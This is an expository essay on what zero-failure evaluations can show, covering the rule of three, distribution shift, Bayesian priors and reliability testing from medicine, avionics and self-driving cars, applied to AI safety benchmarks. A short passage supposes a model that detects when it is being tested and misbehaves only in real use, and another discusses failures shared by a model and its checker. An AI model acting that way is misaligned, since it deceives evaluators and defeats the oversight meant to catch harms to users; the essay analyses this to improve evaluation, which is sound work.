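*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the bound this way for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The same equation, solved for n instead, gave the sample sizes needed to see a region.

For α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.00299. When n is large, α^(1/n) = e^(−ln(1/α)/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so the bound is approximately ln(1/α)/n. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, the 95% bound is approximately 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. The 99% bound is approximately 4.6/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 inputs, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives an exact bound of 14% and an approximate bound of 15%.

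Doctors know the rule mainly from "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

Eypasch and his co-authors, who were surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4%, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12%, for a series of about 25. They concluded that a single small series provides almost no evidence about whether an operation is safe.

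### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes how often the method works. Suppose evaluators test many models and calculate an upper bound for each from the number of failures they see. The bound is 3/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. At least 95% of these bounds will be above the model's true failure rate, whatever that rate is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* therefore distinguishes the procedure, which has a known success rate, from any single interval it produces.

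After a clean evaluation of 1,000 inputs, the probability that p is below 0.003 also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose every model that a company builds fails on 0.5% of inputs. Fewer than 1% of its 1,000-input evaluations will be clean, but p will be above 0.003 in every one of those. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists concluding that the probability is 95% among the common misinterpretations. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found that such errors are widespread even among experienced and highly educated people.

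The 95% confidence level also holds only if evaluators report every result. Suppose a developer's models all fail on 0.3% of inputs, and the developer tests ten versions on 1,000 fresh inputs each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. If the developer reports only that version's result, readers can't rely on the bound calculated from it.

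The upper bound can be far above the true failure rate, so it is not an estimate of that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make organs show up in scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, but this is no reason to think that the new agent is worse. If both agents had the same risk, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

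Using the bound as a cautious estimate can make a later calculation less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of these authors was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. From those results, the rule of three puts the false positive rate at no more than 0.023%. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate were as high as the bound, the girl would have had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With the observed rate of zero, the chance would have been 100%. Assuming a high false positive rate makes the disease look less likely, which can lead someone to dismiss a real case. An evaluator makes the same mistake by assuming the worst about a grader that has never wrongly flagged an answer, and then dismissing its first flag.

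### The exclusion curve

The share of test inputs that fall in a region and fail, εq, can't be larger than the average failure rate p. The upper bound on p is therefore also an upper bound on εq, whatever the background failure rate is. At 95% confidence, a clean evaluation rejects a region only if

εq > 3/n

On a graph of q against ε, the boundary is the curve q = 3/(nε). A clean evaluation rules out the regions above the curve, which are large or fail often, but not those below it. The table gives the smallest region mass that a clean evaluation rules out.

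| Regional failure rate q | 1,000 clean inputs | 10,000 clean inputs | 100,000 clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | none | 30% | 3% |

If a model doesn't fail on any of 1,000 sampled inputs, the evaluator can rule out a region where the model always fails only if that region makes up more than 0.3% of the test distribution. If the model fails on 10% of inputs in the region, the region must make up more than 3%. If the model fails on only 0.1% of them, the evaluator cannot rule out the region even if it contains every possible input.

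The running example lies well below the curve for 1,000 inputs, since εq = 0.0005. With no background failures, a model with this region would pass all 1,000 inputs 61% of the time. Even if it failed on every input in the region, it would still pass them all 37% of the time. Rejecting the region with q = 0.5 takes 5,990 inputs without a failure, the same number that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one of its failures.

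The 5% threshold is a convention, so regions just either side of the curve differ little. If εq is 3/n, the chance of an evaluation with no failures is 5%. That chance is 22% if εq is half as large, 74% if it is a tenth as large, and 0.25% if it is twice as large.

The bound applies to a model's total failure rate. After 1,000 clean inputs, the evaluator can't reject a model with one region in which εq = 0.0025, or one with five separate regions like the one in the running example. Seven such regions would total 0.0035, which is above the bound.

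If the grader catches only a fraction r of failures, a clean result bounds rεq, rather than εq, by 3/n, so the bound on εq rises to 3/(rn). With 1,000 inputs and r = 0.2, the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Kaur observes that a stricter judge, one that also counts borderline answers as harmful, raises the rate that the evaluator is trying to bound. A clean result from the stricter judge is stronger evidence, because more kinds of answers would have counted as failures.

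An evaluator who can tell which inputs belong to the region can bound q directly. If m inputs from the region all pass, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m when m is large. Drug safety specialists use the same approximation, called the rule of three, for subgroups of patients such as an age group, dividing 3 by the number of patients in the subgroup. A thousand random inputs contain on average one from a region of mass 0.001, and a single pass gives an upper bound of 95%. Ten passes, which would take about 10,000 random inputs, lower the bound only to 26%.

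### A billion uses

Expected failures grow in proportion to use. If people use a model N times, with inputs from the same distribution as the test, an evaluation of n inputs with no failures is consistent with up to 3N/n expected failures. With n = 1,000 and a billion uses, this is three million. A service with ten million requests a day would reach a billion uses in 100 days, with up to 30,000 expected failures a day.

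The true number may be far lower, or even zero. But the clean evaluation doesn't justify promising a long run without failures. If the failure rate is exactly at the bound, the chance of seeing no failures is about 95% over 17 uses but only 5% over 1,000.

To limit the expected number of failures in N uses to one, the evaluator needs to test 3N inputs without a failure. This is easy for a program that will run ten times, which needs 30 inputs. A service with ten million requests a day needs about 11 billion to limit expected failures to one per year.

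### Software for aircraft

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that controls aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill people. Their example was a requirement that the probability of failure in a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. If failures arrive at a constant rate, software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours.

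A tester with one copy would wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. The tester must wait for three failures to have a 5% chance of rejecting software that meets the requirement and about a 1% chance of accepting software that fails ten times as often. That takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. For a test without failures, the rule of three requires 30 billion hours, which would also take 10,000 copies about 342 years.

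The time depends on how much faster the tester can supply inputs than they arrive in use. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so a test that runs at the same speed saves no time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input per day, and the tester could check each in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. They don't find this very encouraging, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and the tester must also work out whether each answer was right.

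Cheaper computers have since made larger tests possible. A million simulated copies would accumulate 30 billion hours in about three and a half years. Such a test would be convincing only if the simulator produced the same mix of situations as real flights, including the rare ones.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to avoid such long testing. The first is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend fitted to these data continued, each further repair would cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value, and the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But each bug would take about four times as long to find as the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

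The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testing each version on a million inputs would then provide much of the evidence needed to show that the system is safe. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

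A test with no failures can't show whether the remaining failures are independent. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the versions are independent, joint failures should occur about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually occurred once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still show no joint failure 92% of the time. By the rule of three, a year without one rules out only joint failure rates above one in 2,900 hours. An AI developer who uses a second model to check the first one's answers has the same problem, because the failures that matter are the ones both models miss.

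Butler and Finelli conclude that the industry must either accept a lower reliability requirement or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. Their argument shows that testing alone can't establish that software is very reliable, but not that such software is impossible to build.

### When the region is commoner in use

Every bound so far assumes that deployment inputs come from the test distribution. Kaur lists this as one of three conditions that any evaluation must meet before we can draw conclusions about deployment from its results. The other two are a large enough sample and good behaviour that extends beyond the specific test prompts.

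If the region's share of inputs changes from ε to ε′ and the model's behaviour stays the same, the region's contribution to the failure rate changes from εq to ε′q. A clean evaluation gives an upper bound of 3/n on εq. Multiplying both sides by ε′/ε gives the bound for use:

ε′q ≤ (ε′/ε) · 3/n

Suppose a region makes up one test input in 10,000 but one use in 100, and the model fails on half the inputs in it. Then ε = 0.0001, ε′ = 0.01 and q = 0.5. The chance that 1,000 test inputs show no failure is (1 − 0.00005)^1,000, or about 95%. In use, the model fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one use in 200. An evaluator who applied the rule of three directly to use would report a failure rate of at most 0.3%, below the actual 0.5%. A 95% bound should be wrong in at most one evaluation out of 20, but this error would occur in about 19 out of 20.

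The corrected bound is 100 × 0.003 = 0.3, or 30%. This bound is useless because the region makes up only 1% of uses, so it can't cause failures in more than 1% of uses. The next table shows how slowly the corrected bound improves.

| Clean test inputs | Bound on the failure rate in the test distribution | Bound on the region's failures as a share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% (the whole region) |
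| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% (the whole region) |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

If the first 30,000 evaluation inputs produce no failures, the evaluator still can't set a limit on the region's failures in use at 95% confidence, because on average no more than three of those inputs come from the region. After 100,000 evaluation inputs with no failures, the evaluator knows as much about the region's failures in use as after 1,000 inputs drawn from actual use with no failures.

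The same reasoning bounds the average failure rate in use. If no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in the test, this rate is at most W times the rate in the test, so its upper bound is 3W/n. Finding W is hard because the evaluator has to know about every kind of input that might be much more common in use than in the test. The bound also assumes that the model responds to an input the same way in both settings.

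If the test distribution contains no inputs from the region, then ε = 0 and the ratio ε′/ε has no finite value. The evaluator learns nothing about q, however many inputs they draw. For example, a million English prompts with no failures don't put a bound on the failure rate for Welsh prompts, unless the evaluator has another reason to think the model handles both languages alike.

The ratio can also vary widely between users. Srivastava gives the example of a language model tested on prompts that rarely contain toxic language, although some users write that way most of the time. Toxic prompts might make up 0.1% of the test and 0.2% of all use, a ratio of 2. For a user who writes only toxic prompts, the ratio is 1,000, and 1,000 test inputs without a failure put no limit on that user's failure rate.

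### Why a better formula doesn't help

A more sophisticated statistical method can't make up for test inputs that all miss the region. Srivastava's lower bound on the error in estimating the failure rate in use is (ε′/4)(1 − ε)^n when the unsafe model always fails in the region. The bound applies to every method that uses only random test inputs and the model's answers to them. The proof uses *Le Cam's two-point method*, a standard statistical technique that reduces estimation to telling two possibilities apart.

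The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only inside the region. If their failure rates differ by L inside the region, they differ by ε′L in use. The evaluator receives one of the two models, chosen by a coin flip. They test it on n random inputs and estimate its failure rate in use.

1. With probability (1 − ε)^n, none of the inputs falls in the region. Both models would then have given the same answers, so the results contain no information about which model the evaluator has.
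2. Any estimate lies nearer to one model's true failure rate than to the other's, so it amounts to a guess about which model this is. Without information, the guess is wrong half the time.
3. When the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least half the difference between the two rates, or ε′L/2.

Multiplying these three numbers gives an average error of at least

(1 − ε)^n · 1/2 · ε′L/2 = (ε′L/4)(1 − ε)^n

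Since this is an average over the two models, the expected error must be at least this large for one of them.

Counting the evaluator's errors directly could double the bound, replacing the 4 with a 2. When both models give the same answers, the evaluator makes the same estimate for both. The distances from that estimate to the two true rates add up to at least ε′L, so they average at least ε′L/2.

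In the example with ε = 0.0001 and ε′ = 0.01, suppose the safe model never fails and the unsafe one fails on half the inputs in the region, so L = 0.5. A single test input from the region may then not reveal the unsafe model. Srivastava covers this case by replacing (1 − ε)^n with (1 − cε)^n, where c measures how well a single answer in the region separates the models, here 0.5. With 1,000 test inputs, the average error is at least 0.12 percentage points, or 0.24 with the better constant. An evaluator who always answered 0.25% without testing would be off by 0.25 points for either model. The 1,000 test inputs therefore barely help to tell whether the failure rate in use is 0 or 0.5%.

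Srivastava also considers models that can distinguish tests from real use. If a model misbehaves only when it detects with certainty that it is in real use, then ε = 0 and ε′ may be close to 1. The lower bound is then about L/4 for any number of test inputs.

These are worst cases, because Srivastava constructs the two models to be as hard to distinguish as possible. He doesn't claim that trained models usually have such regions. A real model with a dangerous weakness might also behave slightly oddly on other inputs, and an evaluator could notice that. The bound also covers only evaluators who draw their inputs at random. Testing that chooses each input based on earlier answers needs a separate analysis.

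### How developers report zeros

A reader needs to know n to calculate any of these bounds. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) includes a small audit of how eight AI developers report evaluations in which an unwanted result never or hardly ever occurred. Many of these evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, so a "failure" in the formulas means that the model succeeded at the task.

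For each developer, the audit looked for one suitable claim in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Only three of the selected claims included a count.

| Developer and model | Reported result | What the count refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | attempts at a single task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | reverse-engineering tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |

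Four other claims, from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of defective responses about self-harm for Phi-4-Mini. Without a denominator or a rounding rule, 0% could mean no failures in 20 responses, which leaves an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, or four failures in 1,000, which rounds to 0%. For the eighth developer, Mistral, the audit found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

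The audit can't show how common these practices are. Its selection rule favoured the earliest document with a count and a result at or near zero, so all the selected claims date from 2025. A developer whose selected claim lacks a denominator may well give one elsewhere.

The three counts also measure different things, and Singh warns against treating tasks or attempts as independent trials. OpenAI's ten attempts give an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate at that one task, but no bound for other tasks. Anthropic counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. If the four tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the model could still solve up to 53% of such tasks within 30 attempts.

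A model can fail all 30 attempts on each of four tasks even if its average success rate is well above 2.5%, the upper bound calculated by treating the 120 attempts as independent. Suppose the model always solves a fifth of all such tasks and never solves the rest, so its success rate per attempt, averaged over tasks, is 20%. A random set of four tasks has a 41% chance of containing none that the model can solve, in which case all 120 attempts fail.

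The opposite mistake is to try each task only once and assume that a task passed once will always pass. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran nine models as agents 2,128 times and recorded whether they did damage through actions that they couldn't undo. No task led to damage every time. As models became more capable, the number of tasks with any damage fell from seven out of 20 to one. In an exploratory test of the most capable models, that last task still led to damage in about half the runs. A single run of all 20 tasks would look clean about half the time, while five runs of each task would reveal the damage about 97% of the time. If all five runs were clean on every task, the evaluator would have 100 clean runs but only 20 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample, the agent could still do damage on about 14% of similar tasks.

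## How much should a clean evaluation change one's beliefs?

A clean evaluation makes a high-failure region less likely, but how likely one remains also depends on how likely it was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

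The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the model either has a region that causes failures at rate εq, or has no region and never fails. A model with the region passes all n random inputs with probability (1 − εq)^n, and a model without it always passes them. The likelihood ratio of a clean evaluation is therefore

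(1 − εq)^n / 1 ≈ e^(−nεq)

In the running example, the likelihood ratio after 1,000 clean inputs is 0.61. An evaluator who gave the region a 10% chance of existing starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.61 gives odds of 0.067, or a probability of 6.3%. After 5,990 clean inputs, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls to 0.55%.

| Probability of the region before the test | After 1,000 clean inputs | After 5,990 clean inputs |
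|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 38% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 85% | 31% |

Testing 5,990 inputs without a failure is enough to reject the existence of this region at 95% confidence. But someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the region existed, perhaps because the previous version of the model had it, should still give it a 31% chance of existing.

Evaluators seldom know how large a region to look for. Suppose the 10% prior probability is divided equally among three possible regions, with an εq of 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. The likelihood ratios after 1,000 clean inputs are 0.007, 0.61 and 0.95. Their average is 0.52, so the probability that some region exists falls to 5.5%. After 10,000 clean inputs it is still 2.2%, almost all of it from the region with the smallest εq. The probability falls more slowly as testing continues because clean results make the larger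 regions improbable first.

### Comparing two failure rates

Few models never fail, so Kaur compares a model with failure rate p to a safer one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean evaluation is then

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

With p = 0.001, a clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts multiplies the odds of having the worse model by 0.77. An evaluator who started with even odds would still think there was a 44% chance of having the worse model. Lowering the odds by a factor of F takes about 2 ln(F)/p clean prompts.

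| Failure rate p of the worse model | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds by less than half when p is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For harms rarer than this, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

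The factor F that an evaluator needs depends on how bad each wrong decision would be and on the odds before the test. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is worthwhile only when the odds of the worse model are below 1 to 100. An evaluator who starts at even odds needs a hundredfold reduction, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at p = 0.001, while one who starts at a prior probability of 10% needs only about 4,800.

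Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. The worse model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, so the likelihood ratio of the worse model to the better one is about twice as high after one failure in n prompts as after none.

| Failure rate p of the worse model | Likelihood ratio, no failures in 520 | Likelihood ratio, one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
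| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A result with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. The two results are equally strong evidence when one multiplies the odds by the same factor that the other divides them by. With 520 prompts, this happens at p = 0.133%. The single failure is stronger evidence than the clean result at lower rates and weaker evidence at higher rates.

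At p = 1%, Kaur calculates that a clean evaluation provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favour the safer model. In 520 prompts, the worse model would fail about five times and the safer one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than either would usually produce. Kaur notes that one failure stops counting against the model once p exceeds twice the crossing rate. A clean evaluation therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when p is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

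These results depend heavily on the assumption that the safer model fails exactly half as often as the worse one. The likelihood ratio for a clean evaluation depends almost entirely on the difference between the two failure rates. For 520 prompts, it is 0.77 both when comparing 0.1% with 0.05% and when comparing the running example's 0.05% with zero. But a single failure multiplies the odds by 1.54 in the first comparison, while in the second it rules out the safer model, which never fails. If the safer model failed a hundredth as often as the worse one, a single failure at p = 0.1% would multiply the odds by about 60.

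The size of the smallest region that an affordable benchmark can give evidence against depends less on this choice. If the alternative is a model that never fails, 100,000 prompts without a failure at least halve the odds that the region exists when εq is at least one in 144,000. With q = 0.5, the region must contain at least one input in 72,000.

Both of the hypotheses being compared can also be wrong. A clean AdvBench run lowers the odds of p = 1% relative to p = 0.5% by a factor of 14, which Kaur calls a substantial claim for a laboratory to be able to make. But a model with the 0.5% rate would pass all 520 prompts only 7% of the time, so a clean run is better evidence for a rate well below 0.5% than for either of these two.

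### Eight test suites

Kaur then calculated what eight published sets of safety tests could show. The figures below give the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass every prompt in five of those sets, calculated separately for each set.

| Test suite | Prompts | Chance of no failures at p = 1% | Chance of no failures at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% |
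| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | below 0.01% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%. None has enough prompts to do so at a rate of 0.1%. Detecting a difference between two models' failure rates is harder than bounding the rate of one. The suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

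The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates and treated the prompts as independent, so the results don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a "harm rate" of 1% doesn't mean the same thing for both. The prompts also differ from ordinary use. On one measure of textual similarity, where higher means more alike, prompts within a benchmark scored about 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with 9,089 real user queries. Kaur points out that real attackers' prompts might be closer to the benchmarks, but knows of no large public collection of them to check this.

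The likelihood ratio also applies to tests in which an expert tries to make the model fail. Suppose a full campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at p = 0.001. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15 = 0.67. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Measuring the 90% figure requires a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

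### Predicting a long run without failures

An evaluator may care less about whether a region exists than about whether the model will fail in its next million uses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this question for software that has run for time t₀ without failing. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. To represent ignorance of λ, they treat every value as equally plausible before the test.

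Software with rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so low rates become more plausible and high ones less. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the belief in each rate after the test is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further time t is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After any period without failures, the chance of another equally long one is therefore 50%. Counting inputs instead of hours, a model that has passed 1,000 tests has a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses without a failure. For a million uses the chance is

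1,000/(1,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

Raising it to 95% would take 19 million clean tests.

The evaluator in the first example would instead put the chance of a million uses without failure at about 93.7%. That evaluator began 90% sure that the model never fails and is 93.7% sure after 1,000 clean inputs, and a model with the region would almost certainly fail at some point in a million uses. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.1% and 93.7% comes entirely from what the evaluator assumed beforehand.

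Both starting points are hard to defend. Littlewood and Strigini call their own ignorance prior rather unrealistic. A flat prior on failure probabilities between 0 and 1 means being 99.9% sure, before any test, that the model fails on more than one in a thousand inputs. It also gives zero probability to the model never failing.

They therefore also tried more confident priors. In their example, software must have at least a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have seen it run for 1,000. One prior that leads testers to conclude that the software meets this requirement already gave it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised that by only 4.2 percentage points. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%. Testers can therefore reach this conclusion after such a short test only if they nearly believed it beforehand.

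### Which prior?

Standard "noninformative" priors, often chosen to limit the prior's influence on the result, work when there are plenty of failures to count. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, finds that the usual choices distort the results most when there are few failures. After 1,000 clean inputs, a flat prior gives a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.30%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, that bound is 0.19%. A third family of priors can make it arbitrarily close to zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the flat prior, one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three.

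Winkler and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead use a prior based on what they already know. For the new contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, a flat prior assumes an even chance that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe. Their prior for the new agent has an average risk of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average risk falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with an upper limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

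For the newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder, the prior for the test's false positive rate had an average of one in 1,000. After 13,000 correct negatives, the average fell to one in 14,000, which gave the girl a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. That is almost three times the chance given by the rule of three, which is supposed to be cautious.

García-Pérez objects in *Bayesian Estimation with Informative Priors is Indistinguishable from Data Falsification* that such a prior has the same effect as adding made-up observations to the data. The two are equivalent, and the prior for the contrast agent counts as 28 imaginary patients, of whom 0.042 had a reaction. But a flat prior also adds imaginary patients, one with a reaction and one without, so avoiding informative priors doesn't avoid the problem. If the evaluator publishes an informative prior and the reasons for it, readers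 can at least check it.

A more serious difficulty is that a complete prior contains assumptions the evaluator didn't intend. Winkler and colleagues made two judgments about the contrast agent, then fitted a standard curve, the beta distribution, to them. Before any patient is tested, that curve also implies a chance of about two in three that the risk is below one in a million, although neither judgment included this claim. When the data contain no reactions, the final answer depends heavily on this part of the curve.

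### The least favourable prior

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the judgments they can justify. Many priors agree with those judgments, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They compared it with a well-known study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how far such cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

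In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused deaths at a rate p of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate does not exceed p, which is the figure RAND gives. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developers aimed for a rate g one hundred times lower than p, and that before any road testing the assessor assigns probability d to their having missed this target.

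The least favourable prior places all of this doubt just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. It places the rest exactly at g, giving the car no credit for being even better than planned. The odds of the unsafe rate are then d/(1 − d) before the test. A distance of n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^(−n(p − g)), just as a clean evaluation did for Kaur's two models. For 95% confidence the odds must fall to 1 to 19, so

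n = ln(19d/(1 − d))/(p − g)

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with strong prior confidence needs 206 million fewer miles than RAND's figure, and one with weak prior confidence needs 201 million more. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly RAND's figure. In the last row, the assessor already has the required confidence, so the road test is unnecessary.

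The conservative method doesn't always reduce the number of miles required. However far the cars drive, it cannot support a claim that the death rate is below the developers' goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is that low. The method can also require more miles than a flat prior if a death occurs. After one death, showing a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence.

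Software updates raise a further problem, which AI developers also face. Suppose a company replaces a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met the goal, but has only 80% confidence that the second is no worse than the first.

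Specifying less of the prior can greatly increase the number of clean tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough. They then keep only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and a second, higher limit, and above that second limit. Depending on the second limit, the least favourable prior with the same three probabilities requires about 39,000 to 47,000 clean tests, so the shape of the flat prior had been substituting for roughly nine-tenths of those tests.

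The least favourable prior also depends on the question being asked. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is cautious for judging whether the failure rate is below a limit can be too optimistic for estimating the average failure rate. Salako and Zhao find that when test results may be related to one another and prior evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. This can happen because a system that is not quite good enough can also produce a long run of passes if each result tends to repeat the last.

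### What could justify a strong prior?

The developer's record can help estimate, before evaluation, the chance that a new model has a serious high-failure region. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product from the same development process as an independent trial with an unknown chance of success. If all values of that chance are considered equally likely at first, then after n successes in n attempts the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten earlier models without a serious high-failure region would thus leave a one in 12 chance that the next model has one, close to the 10% in the first example. Reducing this to one in 1,000 would take 998 such models. Even the one in 12 estimate is valid only if someone tested the earlier models well enough to know they had no such region, and if the new model is like them. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no accepted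 measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The system's design may provide better grounds for confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest pairing the car's learned driving software with a simple safety system that can bring it to a stop. Engineers could verify the safety system by conventional methods, and confidence in it would support confidence in the whole system.

Using a second complex system as the backup is less convincing, because of the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently built programs will share failures if some inputs are harder than others. A high-failure region is an extreme case of such a difference in difficulty. Suppose two models each fail half the time in the region of the running example and never elsewhere, so each fails on one input in 2,000 overall. If they fail independently within the region,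 both fail on a quarter of its inputs, or one input in 4,000 overall. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only one input in four million.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, unlike a sample. But the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may leave out whatever causes the failure. The proof may also contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything.

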